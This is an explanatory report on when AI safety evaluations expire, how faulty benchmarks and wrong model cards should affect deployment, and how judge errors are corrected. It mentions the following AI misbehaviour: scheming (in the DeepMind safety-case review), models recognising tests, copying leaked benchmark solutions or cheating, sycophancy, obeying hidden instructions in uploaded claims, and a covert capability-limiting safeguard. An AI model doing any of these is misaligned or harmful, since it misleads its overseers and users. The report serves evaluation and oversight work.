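The model name in an API response doesn't prove that the safety-tested model produced the response, because the provider supplies the name. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine used versioned names and seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the safety tests. Eight published release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. Seven of the companies also ran a chatbot,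 and none of them disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents. An evaluator who records the hash can check months later that the files are identical. Without such a label, a deployer can only repeat its own tests. Even that may breach a contract. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restricted benchmarking, either directly or through clauses about competing products that might cover it. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing by auditors and researchers.

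### Intervals, events and validity windows

A fixed interval is the easiest rule to check. Everyone knows when the next test is due, and the developer can book staff and outside testers for it. Regular tests also catch changes that nobody announced, including better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. However, if changes come at random times and tests come every six months, a change goes untested for three months on average. The developer may also spend money re-testing models that have not changed.

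The alternative is to tie re-testing to events, such as a new snapshot or a new tool. Aviation has a well-developed version of this. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, the standard for software tools used to certify aircraft software. If the tool, its settings and its environment stay the same, its approval stands. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent, or the approval lapses. If the tool itself changes, the applicant must have it approved again, but an impact analysis can show which of the old evidence still holds.

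After a change, the old evidence doesn't count until the applicant shows that it still applies. This is harder to show for AI models. Zietsman notes that aviation standards bodies accept that their methods don't work for machine learning, where the link between requirements and behaviour is statistical. An engineer can often trace which functions a change to ordinary code affects, but nobody can reliably trace the effects of a new sentence in a system prompt, so the impact analysis has to include some testing.

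The US Food and Drug Administration has manufacturers define in advance which changes a medical algorithm may undergo and what level of performance would require a new submission. A deployer could do the same for prompts and filters it expects to adjust often.

Gilda and Gilda propose a validity window, an expiry date that depends on the strength of the evidence. They sort evidence into four tiers and cap how far anyone should trust each:

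- Ratings by another language model or by crowd workers have a cap of 0.70 and might count for weeks.
- Automatic metrics and structured scoring have a cap of 0.85.
- Controlled human studies and A/B tests have a cap of 0.95 and might count for months.
- Mathematical proofs have a cap of 1.00 and could count indefinitely.

Every result would also include its scope, such as the task, language and date. When a result expires, its reliability would fall to a low value that means "uncertain, not disproved". Expiry does not mean the model has failed the test, but nobody may cite the old pass as current.

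Gilda and Gilda also object to averaging results. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence, but only 0.41 for factual accuracy. The average, 0.79, looks respectable despite the poor accuracy. Where one quality depends on another, they recommend using the lowest score. On a public leaderboard of 54 models and ten tests, none of the top five models by average score were in the top five by lowest score.

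Gilda and Gilda anticipate three objections. The first is that using the lowest score is too harsh on a model that does well on nine tests out of ten. They reply that evaluators can choose a milder rule if they disclose it, but that the lowest score is the right default where safety is critical. The second is that teams might rerun an easy test just to renew its date. They answer that this renews only weak evidence, because the cap does not change. The third is that the tiers could become rigid bureaucracy, but they intend the tiers as defaults for the field to adjust. They have not yet tested how quickly results lose their value, so "weeks" and "months" are only suggestions.

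Another problem with their scheme is that stronger evidence does not necessarily stay relevant for longer. Even a well-designed human study of a snapshot becomes irrelevant to users on the day the host replaces that snapshot. Strong evidence can also mislead. The A/B test before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have belonged to the second-highest tier, but it showed only that people liked a version that flattered them. The statement of scope would have been more useful in that case than the cap.

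The three approaches work best together. An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed change can go untested, an event can bring that date forward, and weaker evidence gets an earlier date. If the case for release depends on several results, it expires when the first of them does.

### Capability, drift and component triggers

Laws and company policies often require re-evaluation after a "material" or "substantial" change, usually without defining either word. Abraham and Bucknall would replace these words with three triggers, each with its own duty.

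A capability trigger applies when a model's score on a set of benchmarks crosses a threshold, its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests change significantly, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a calibrated limit while the model's name stays the same. The provider must then update the model's documentation. A component trigger applies when the provider changes part of the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a classifier, the tools or the routing. The provider must log and disclose that change within a fixed period.

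Deployers can set up their own drift trigger if their contract allows it. Suppose a bank sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to its assistant every week. If refusals fall from 98% to 95%, the difference is more than 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The bank should first run the set several times in one week to learn how much the results normally vary. Facchini's five-week repeats suggest that normal variation may be large for some models.

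The component trigger requires too little of providers for some changes. Giving a model access to a payment system may create more risk than a large rise in a benchmark score, yet the provider would only have to disclose it. The capability trigger might also apply, but only after somebody had tested the model with the new tool. A better rule would require a short test after every component change, and a full evaluation if that test finds new abilities or fewer refusals.

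Abraham and Bucknall describe their thresholds as illustrative and acknowledge that providers could tune models to the fixed prompts. Changing the prompts regularly, or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, would reduce this risk but not remove it. The proposal also deals with re-testing and disclosure, and none of its three triggers obliges a provider to restrict or withdraw a model while it waits for new results.

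### What the current safety policies require

Most published schedules apply to reports on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements, but still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, collects other companies' rules as of December 2025. It also quotes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to particular ways of managing severe risks.

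| Policy | Scheduled assessment | What leads to a further assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models | Release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after further training, riskier uses or a serious incident |
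| EU Code of Practice | Updated report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months on a provider's most capable models | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification for accepting the risk no longer holds |
| Microsoft | Check for signs of dangerous abilities at least every six months | The check finds frontier-level abilities |
| Naver | Evaluation every three months, as a goal | Performance has increased sixfold |
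| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment at the first external release of a new frontier model | A later version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better |

Amazon re-evaluates deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model and, by default, to report on risks from internal use every three months.

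OpenAI may skip an update in three situations: the model's abilities have not materially changed, the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code. The first exception makes little allowance for outsiders finding better ways to use the same model. OpenAI may occasionally run lighter tests, for example when it has reason to believe a model's risks have changed, but it does not commit to doing so.

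The rules leave a wider gap for older models. The six-monthly duty in the EU Code applies only to a provider's most capable models, and Google DeepMind's further assessments stop once it deploys a more capable one. A hospital may keep using an older model for another year without any scheduled report having to cover it. Anthropic's rule is better here because it includes every publicly deployed model, but a new report does not guarantee new tests. The list of models must be no more than 30 days old at publication, while the policy's section on Risk Reports sets no maximum age for the test results.

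These rules also do not make an overdue assessment a reason to stop serving a model. Anthropic's sections on Risk Reports and governance set no consequence for a late report, although the company commits to an outside review of its procedures about once a year and to an internal process for reporting breaches. OpenAI's section on model reporting sets no consequence either. METR's excerpts on timing from the other companies' policies contain no rule for a missed assessment.

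The EU Code comes closest to addressing this case. Under its Measure 4.2, signatories may make a model available only if they determine that its severe risks are acceptable, and otherwise must take appropriate measures before proceeding. A provider whose evidence is out of date could hardly make that determination again. But the measure does not state that an earlier determination lapses when a report is late, so a provider could argue that its earlier determination still stands.

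### How long a safety case holds

A developer can also list the conditions that would invalidate its own argument. OpenAI promises to record reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. A review of Google DeepMind's work shows what happens without such a list.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined how long that argument would hold. They pointed to Google DeepMind's assumption, in the model card, that if a model stays below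 an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular testing interval will not reach the dangerous level.

The reviewers' main concern was that the safety case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which the company is working to increase because they make the product more useful. The reviewers recommended that the case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. They also could not tell whether it covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory, so it is unclear whether adding a tool would invalidate the case.

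Outside review also takes up part of the time a safety case remains valid. In Barrett and colleagues' review, six people worked about one day a week for three months. If a safety case holds for six months and a review of that length begins on the first day, half the period has passed before the developer receives the findings.

### Withdraw at expiry or allow a grace period

If the safety evidence expires before new results arrive, the operator can withdraw the model until someone re-tests it, or keep serving it with restrictions for a fixed period.

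One argument for withdrawing a model whose safety evaluations are out of date is that the developer controls the testing schedule and so should bear the consequences of missing it. If the model goes offline on 1 August without a new result, the developer has a strong reason to start testing in June. A grace period weakens that reason, especially if managers expect an extension. Another argument is that no responsible developer would launch a model capable of helping with cyberattacks without valid tests of that ability, so it is hard to see why an old pass should allow such a model to stay in service indefinitely.

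However, a model in service differs from one awaiting release because months of monitoring have produced some evidence about it and people have come to depend on it. The expiry of an evaluation provides no new evidence about the model's behaviour. Withdrawal may also move users to a fallback model with even older test results. And if expiry always means shutdown, developers have a reason to set very long validity periods, or to choose tests they can repeat quickly over more informative ones.

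*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) says that an organisation should take a decision only if the evidence gives more confidence in it than the decision requires. The required confidence should be set in advance, and should be higher where mistakes would do more harm. If the evidence falls short, the organisation can gather more, defer the decision or add controls to compensate. Keeping a model in service with its risky functions off can do less harm than continuing to serve everyone in full, so it requires less confidence. Ageing evidence may therefore still support restricted service after it has ceased to support full service.

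A grace period after a safety test expires is justified only if the operator restricts the model in a way that addresses the risk the test covered. If the test concerned cyberattacks, the operator could turn off code execution and limit security work to verified users. Shortening everyone's conversations would inconvenience people without reducing the risk much. If no suitable restriction exists and the possible harm is severe, the operator should withdraw the model on the expiry date.

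The period also needs a firm end. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, covered a similar situation: a model that needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately. Anthropic promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels until the safeguards were ready, but that commitment had no deadline. For an overdue test, 30 days would be a reasonable limit if testing has already begun. There should be no second extension, and the model should go offline automatically on day 31.

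A grace period makes less sense when the evaluations expired because of a change to the system, because the operator can usually reverse the change and return to the configuration it tested. Reversing it is often quicker than re-testing and much less disruptive than withdrawing the model.

### A six-month window that ends in month three

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to read claims and draft replies, and a clerk approves every draft. The insurer finishes testing the assistant on 1 February and treats the results as valid for six months, until 31 July. On 20 April the product team asks to let the assistant pay claims of up to £500 by itself. The snapshot will stay the same, but the assistant will have access to a payment tool.

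The insurer goes through its results one by one, as an aviation applicant would.

| Test of 1 February | Status with the payment tool |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of summaries of 500 past claims | Probably still applies. The insurer repeats 100 claims, because the tool's instructions lengthen the prompt. |
| Equal treatment of customers with different names | Expired. The test compared the wording of drafts, and the assistant will now decide who gets paid. |
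| Resistance to instructions hidden in uploaded documents, with no failures in 3,000 attempts | Expired. The assistant had no means of making a payment during the test. |
| Refusal to give dangerous information | Applies until 31 July if a short repeat test finds no change. |

The old result from the test for hidden instructions isn't enough, even if the failure rate stays the same. By the rule of three, 3,000 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000. If 200 claims a day contain hidden instructions, that could mean one failure every five days. The insurer accepted this while a clerk read each draft, but with the payment tool, every failure could send a fraudster up to £500.

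The insurer decides to tolerate at most one such payment a month, or one failure in about 6,000 hostile claims. It therefore needs about 18,000 test attempts without a failure, six times as many as before. It runs them in a copy of the system where the tool moves no real money, and keeps the tool switched off for customers until the tests are complete.

Suppose an engineer had turned the tool on without waiting, and the insurer noticed on 22 April. The safest response is to turn it off and check every payment made in those two days. The assistant is then back in its tested configuration, and the February results apply again if nothing else has changed. If the insurer has a strong reason to keep the tool running, it could have a clerk approve each payment for up to 14 days. The tool would turn off automatically on 6 May unless the assistant had passed the new tests.

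If the assistant passes on 4 May, the new payment results are valid until 3 November. The accuracy and refusal results still expire on 31 July, because the short repeats in April checked only that the tool had not changed the old results. The insurer should therefore begin the full accuracy and refusal tests in June. If they are late, the newer payment results cannot replace them, and the assistant enters its grace period on 1 August with restrictions on the functions those tests cover.

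## When a benchmark or its scoring was wrong

Some safety results were wrong from the start because the questions, reference answers or scoring software had a fault. An expiry date doesn't protect against these errors, because it is meant for results that were right when the test was run but have since gone out of date.

If a benchmark result was wrong from the start, the developer has to reopen every decision that relied on it, including decisions about older models. Rolling back to an earlier version may not be safe either, because that version may have passed the same faulty test. If the result was correct but is now out of date, the original release decision was sound and the developer only needs new evidence.

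Some faults begin after a benchmark is already in use. OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer, includes tasks that use websites. According to a list on the LessWrong page *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, changes to those websites broke the code that checks the results, which understated performance in the Chrome section by 28%. Results from before the changes could still be right, so an evaluator would need to find out when the fault began.

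### How benchmarks go wrong

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Software called a harness gives the tasks to the model, collects its answers and passes them to a scorer, which may be a program, another language model or a person.

| Fault | Usual effect | How to correct the result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | The model looks less able than it is | Correct the answers and re-score the saved replies |
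| Leaked items | The model looks more able or safer than it is | Test again with unpublished items |
| A scorer that misses failures | The model looks more able or safer than it is | Re-score the saved replies with a better scorer or human readers |
| A broken harness | The error can go either way | Re-score if the raw outputs survive, otherwise test again |
| A model that recognises the test | The model looks safer than it is, or hides an ability | Test again under conditions that resemble ordinary use |

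Gilda and Gilda found a serious fault in their own harness, about 3,700 lines of Python and Go code written to compare AI agents on machine-learning research tasks. A default value in one language hid the verdict computed in the other, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Their unit tests, integration tests and output checks all missed the fault, and they found it only through a forensic analysis of the database.

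As a simple precaution, evaluators can include a few tasks with known results. If a script written to crash appears in the final database as a success, the evaluator should distrust the whole run. But a strange score doesn't prove that the harness is broken. Gilda and Gilda suspected a fault when scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result, but the cause was a component that the language model kept choosing.

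If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the error is harder to correct because the saved replies are unrepresentative. An evaluator can put the same harmful requests to the model in an obvious test and in realistic customer conversations. If the model refuses 99% in the test and 93% in the conversations, the lower figure is probably the better estimate of its refusal rate in deployment. Part of the gap could come from the conversations being longer, so the evaluator should also try long conversations that look like tests.

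### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model receives the code and a description of a bug, and must write a fix that passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewers for each problem.

Even so, the set contained many errors. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full set. The true share could be higher,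 because OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably.

Those faults lowered models' scores, while exposure to the benchmark during training raised them. Every model that OpenAI examined had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. Because scores could be wrong in either direction, they could not show on their own whether a model was better or worse than it appeared. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

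That recommendation lasted until July. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

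Others had already noticed problems with SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes an outside auditor who found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable and reported this to the benchmark's repository, but got no reply. OpenAI did not name a replacement when it retracted its recommendation.

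### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if every model they tried got it wrong. This kept out easy questions but favoured those with wrong reference answers, because a model that answered such a question correctly was marked wrong. Human reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

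Such a filter can greatly increase the share of faulty questions. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong reference answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%.

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam differ. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, found about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 18% of answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, and 15.4% across the whole set. Their 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, so part of the gap comes from how much evidence is required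 to count an answer as wrong.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in the HLE benchmark. The team accepted 668 as published, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. The original benchmark had therefore understated what these models could do. The work comes from Alibaba, which develops its own models. The team used models' answers as one of its checks, but human experts made the final decisions.

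Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the benchmark's makers paid people to report errors and, by April 2025, had removed questions with confirmed errors and questions that were easy to answer with a web search. The makers later announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. FutureHouse released a smaller set of checked questions.

### Why the direction of the error matters

None of these audits or news reports mentions anyone withdrawing a deployed model because of the errors. OpenAI says evaluation results inform its deployment and safety decisions, but neither of its audits lists the releases that relied on the faulty scores.

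An error that overstates a model's ability seldom justifies withdrawal. Customers get a weaker product than they expected and may want to switch, but taking the model away would not help those who still find it useful. Correcting the published score is usually enough. The main exception is when people's safety depends on the ability. If a hospital relies on an assistant to spot urgent cases and the assistant's accuracy was overstated, more patients are at risk than the hospital thought, and the hospital should at least restrict that use.

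An error that understates danger is more serious because a correct result might have prevented the release. Users may already face a risk that the developer had decided not to accept.

A benchmark that is too strict can be harmless in a product comparison, but in a safety test it can matter as much as one that is too lenient, because it understates what a model can do. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 60% of the tasks in a cyberattack benchmark. A model completes 50%, but 30% of the tasks are broken and impossible to complete. Its score on the working tasks is 50/70, or about 71%, so it should have had the safeguards.

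### Tracing a fault to release decisions

When someone reports a credible fault, the developer should stop using the benchmark for new releases and preserve the saved replies, settings and scores. It can then work through four steps:

1. List every release decision that cited the benchmark, including those that cited it only through a combined index.
2. Ask whether each decision would stand without the result.
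3. Re-score the saved replies, or repeat the test where re-scoring cannot correct the fault.
4. Keep, restrict or withdraw each model according to the corrected result.

The first step is much easier if the original report named the decisions that depended on it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) lists this "decision linkage" among the things an evaluation report should contain, along with the results that would trigger particular actions. The paper's system also traces a combined score back to the benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it. Without this tracing, a developer could overlook a release that cited an overall coding score but never mentioned SWE-Bench Pro.

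In the second step, a reviewer removes the faulty result and rereads the case for release. If several other independent tests covered the same risk, the model can usually stay in use during re-scoring. Gilda and Gilda point out that three ratings by language models from the same family do not count as three separate pieces of evidence. If all the safety tests used the same faulty scorer, the developer has to recheck them all. If the result was the only evidence about a severe risk, the developer should restrict the relevant functions immediately, as it would if the evaluation had expired.

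Outsiders will often struggle to repeat the test. In the public records that Reuel and colleagues collected, 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was rarely a second result to compare. The developer's archive may be the only practical starting point for repeating the test.

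After re-scoring, the developer can keep the model deployed if the corrected result meets the original limit. If the result is uncertain or slightly over the limit, restricting the affected use may be enough. Withdrawal is appropriate when the corrected result clearly breaks a limit on severe harm and no restriction on use would fix the problem.

### Correcting a harmful-reply rate

Suppose a developer gives a model 500 test requests and will release it only if no more than 3% of the replies are harmful. The scorer flags ten replies, people confirm that all ten are harmful, and the model passes at 2%. After release, the developer tries the scorer on 100 other replies that people have judged harmful, and it catches only 60. The corrected rate is:

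2% ÷ 0.60 ≈ 3.3%

The model now fails, but both figures behind the corrected rate are uncertain. The 95% interval is about 1.1% to 3.6% for 10 harmful replies in 500, and about 50% to 69% for the scorer's 60 catches out of 100. Together they put the corrected rate between roughly 1.8% and 6.3%. Nearly all of that width comes from having found only ten harmful replies, so a larger audit of the scorer would narrow the range very little.

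The original pass was also weaker than it looked because its interval extended above 3%. A stricter release rule would require the upper end of the interval to fall below the limit. With 500 tests and a perfect scorer, the model could then pass with at most seven harmful replies.

The easiest next step is for people to read the 490 replies that the scorer passed, which should include about seven harmful ones. If they find seven, the rate becomes 17 in 500, or 3.4%, with an interval of about 2.1% to 5.4%. This result doesn't depend on the scorer, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is above 3%. Reliably distinguishing 3.3% from 3% would take more than 20,000 tests. The developer should restrict the risky use while it gathers more evidence.

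The calculation also depends on people having confirmed the ten flags. If they had not, the developer would need to allow for safe replies that the scorer wrongly flagged:

corrected rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe replies that the scorer flags. If it were just 1%, the corrected rate would be (2% − 1%) ÷ (60% − 1%), or about 1.7%, and the model would pass.

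Language-model scorers produce both false positives and false negatives. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 replies and found 26 harmful ones that the automated judge had missed. The paper gives the false-negative rate as 9.6%, but that divides the 26 misses by all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that about 194 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones, which is the rate needed to correct its scores.

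In *SARSteer* (2025), the judge missed only 3 of 186 harmful replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. It therefore rated 45% of the sample harmful, while human readers rated 37% harmful. Correcting only for the missed replies would have raised the estimate further above the human figure.

False alarms are a particular problem when evaluators try an attack many times and count it as successful if the judge flags even one reply. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 independent safe replies. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

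Human readers sometimes disagree about what is harmful. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) keeps disputed replies as a separate category and leaves them out of its failure rates. A developer could also calculate the rate with every disputed reply counted as harmful. If that rate would change the release decision, the developer should settle the disputes before relying on the result.

### Retiring a benchmark

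Benchmark makers can correct wrong reference answers, but they cannot remove leaked answers from models that have already trained on them. A leaked benchmark therefore usually needs new questions. Its old scores may remain on leaderboards and in model cards for years, so readers need to know that those scores are no longer reliable.

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues published in June 2026, have a place to record this. Their reporting list covers the benchmark's governance, versioning, any criteria for re-evaluation, documentation and maintenance support. The lifecycle_status field shows whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded by a newer version.

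The field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the field was new and voluntary and the software could not fill it in automatically. But deployers cannot yet rely on the field to check whether a benchmark is still sound.

A useful retirement notice would list the affected versions and dates, describe the fault and whether it made models look better or worse, and name any replacement. When Scale AI finalised Humanity's Last Exam, it moved the old leaderboard to a "Legacy" section and renamed that version "HLE-preview", which made the two sets of scores harder to confuse.

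Developers can stop using a faulty benchmark before its makers act, but they may be tempted to reject tests on which their own models do badly. They should therefore publish examples of the faults and, where possible, let outsiders check them. They should also tell the people responsible for models already in service, because a notice aimed only at researchers may never reach a deployer that chose its model based on the old score.

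## When the model card is wrong

Even a sound test can mislead deployers if the developer reports it incorrectly. A model card may give the wrong score, leave out a limitation, or describe a version of the model that nobody is using. Most of these errors need only a correction, but some remove the deployer's reason for choosing the model or the developer's reason for releasing it.

### Whose decision would have changed

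The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. Mislabeling a chart of honesty scores as "dishonesty" adds only three letters but reverses the result for every model on the chart, while reporting a score of 70.6% as 70.7% will rarely matter.

A better test is whether a deployer, or the committee that approved the release, would have decided otherwise had the card been right. The answer can differ between the two because the committee usually sees internal results. Suppose a committee approves a model knowing that it gives harmful replies to 4% of test requests, but someone types 0.4% into the card. The committee's decision stands, but a school that accepts at most 1% has chosen a model it would have rejected. If the committee also saw 0.4%, the developer has to reopen the release decision, as it would after finding a fault in a benchmark.

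Developers rarely know what limits deployers apply, so they should notify deployers whenever a correction could plausibly matter to some of them, and let each one judge whether it does. Sending a notice takes little effort and does not interrupt service. Restricting or withdrawing a model needs stronger grounds, such as a corrected result that breaks the developer's own release limit.

| Error | Usual response | Why |
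|---|---|---|
| Typing slip | Correct the card and date the change | No decision changes, unless the slip reverses a meaning |
| Wrong score | Correct it, and notify deployers if it could cross a limit they use; restrict or withdraw if it breaks a limit on severe harm | Many score changes are too small to affect a choice |
| Missing limitation | Notify deployers and restrict the affected use until someone has tested it | Deployers may be using the model where it is weak |
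| Undisclosed safeguard | Notify deployers and make the safeguard visible | Their own tests may have measured deliberately weakened replies |
| Undisclosed training fault | Notify deployers and review the case for release; restrict or withdraw if that case no longer holds | The fault may have damaged a property that the safety argument relied on |
| Wrong licence or data source | Notify deployers at once, and withdraw the model if the developer had no right to supply it | A corrected card cannot give a deployer rights it never had |
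| Card describes a different snapshot | Return to the tested snapshot, or restrict the model during new tests; withdraw it if neither would control a severe risk | The results may not apply to the model in use |

A licence error can force a withdrawal even when the model is safe. Suppose a card permits commercial use, but the developer built the model from another company's weights, licensed for research only. A business using the model may have to stop. If the developer can buy the missing rights within days, deployers may need only a notice and a short pause.

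### Slips and wrong scores

Anthropic's changelogs contain many small corrections. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowers the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%, after better software found three more instances of cheating. A deployer is very unlikely to choose another model because of that change.

Another correction in the same changelog narrowed the wording of a safety commitment. Anthropic had described a promise to write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and changed this to "all future frontier models" to match the original promise. A dated entry is useful to anyone who had relied on the broader version.

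A model card can misdescribe how a developer obtained a result. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of the BenchCAD test in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The original description included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test. The scores stayed the same, but anyone who followed the original description might have obtained different ones.

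An error about training data can change what a score means. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected a statement about ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The company had written that it trained only on the benchmark's public training set, but it had also trained on the public test set. Anthropic replaced the card's original chart of scores on the public test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. The correction affects how people should read the chart, but it is not a safety reason to stop using the model.

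Developers should correct the original card first, because deployers will look there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 contained wrong numbers for the Claude Code Impossible Tasks test. Anthropic published the correct numbers on 5 August 2025 in an addendum about Opus 4.1, but did not fix the original card until 2 September. During those four weeks, a deployer who checked the card for its own model would have found the wrong numbers.

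Sometimes it is better to explain a misleading score in a footnote than to replace it, because readers can then see both the measurement and the reason to discount it. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI kept a score of 0.868 for hateful content and explained that requests to translate such content had caused it. Those requests did not break OpenAI's policies.

### Results for one language out of six

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains a correction that could have mattered a lot to some deployers. xAI measures how often its models answer harmful requests, using several thousand prompts in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. While testing Grok 4.1, the company realised that its earlier cards had reported results for the English prompts only. It published multilingual results for the new model and warned that they were not directly comparable with the old ones. Grok 4.1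 answered 7% of the harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it replied directly.

An overall rate can hide large differences between languages. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of harmful requests in six languages, and answers 7% of them overall but only 2% of those in English. The average for the other five languages is (6 × 7% − 2%) ÷ 5, or 8%. A company serving only English speakers has no reason to change its decision to use the model, while one serving Arabic speakers might have chosen another model or added its own filter.

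The new card gave no rates by language and no multilingual refusal rate for Grok 4, the older model whose users had relied on the faulty figures. A fuller correction would have included both, along with a notice to Grok 4's deployers. Until a deployer has a figure for its own language, it should run a small test itself and restrict sensitive uses if the result is poor.

Accurate text can also leave out something important. xAI wrote in Grok 4.1's model card that training against sycophancy had reduced it. But the card's table showed a sycophancy rate of 19% with reasoning and 23% without, compared with 7% for Grok 4. Both can be true if Grok 4.1's rate was even higher before that training. A counselling service that read only the text might have upgraded from Grok 4 believing that the new model would flatter its clients less.

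### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard that weakened some replies without telling the user. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of its 319-page system card. Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards, by contrast, openly redirected users to a weaker model.

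thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, preserves part of the original passage. Anthropic planned to limit the model's effectiveness by changing prompts, adjusting its internal activity as it wrote, or fine-tuning a small number of parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The low average was a poor guide to the effect on those organisations. If they accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of their requests. They may well have sent more than average, which would make the share smaller. Even so, the safeguard could have affected far more than 0.03% of the requests from a research group working on language models.

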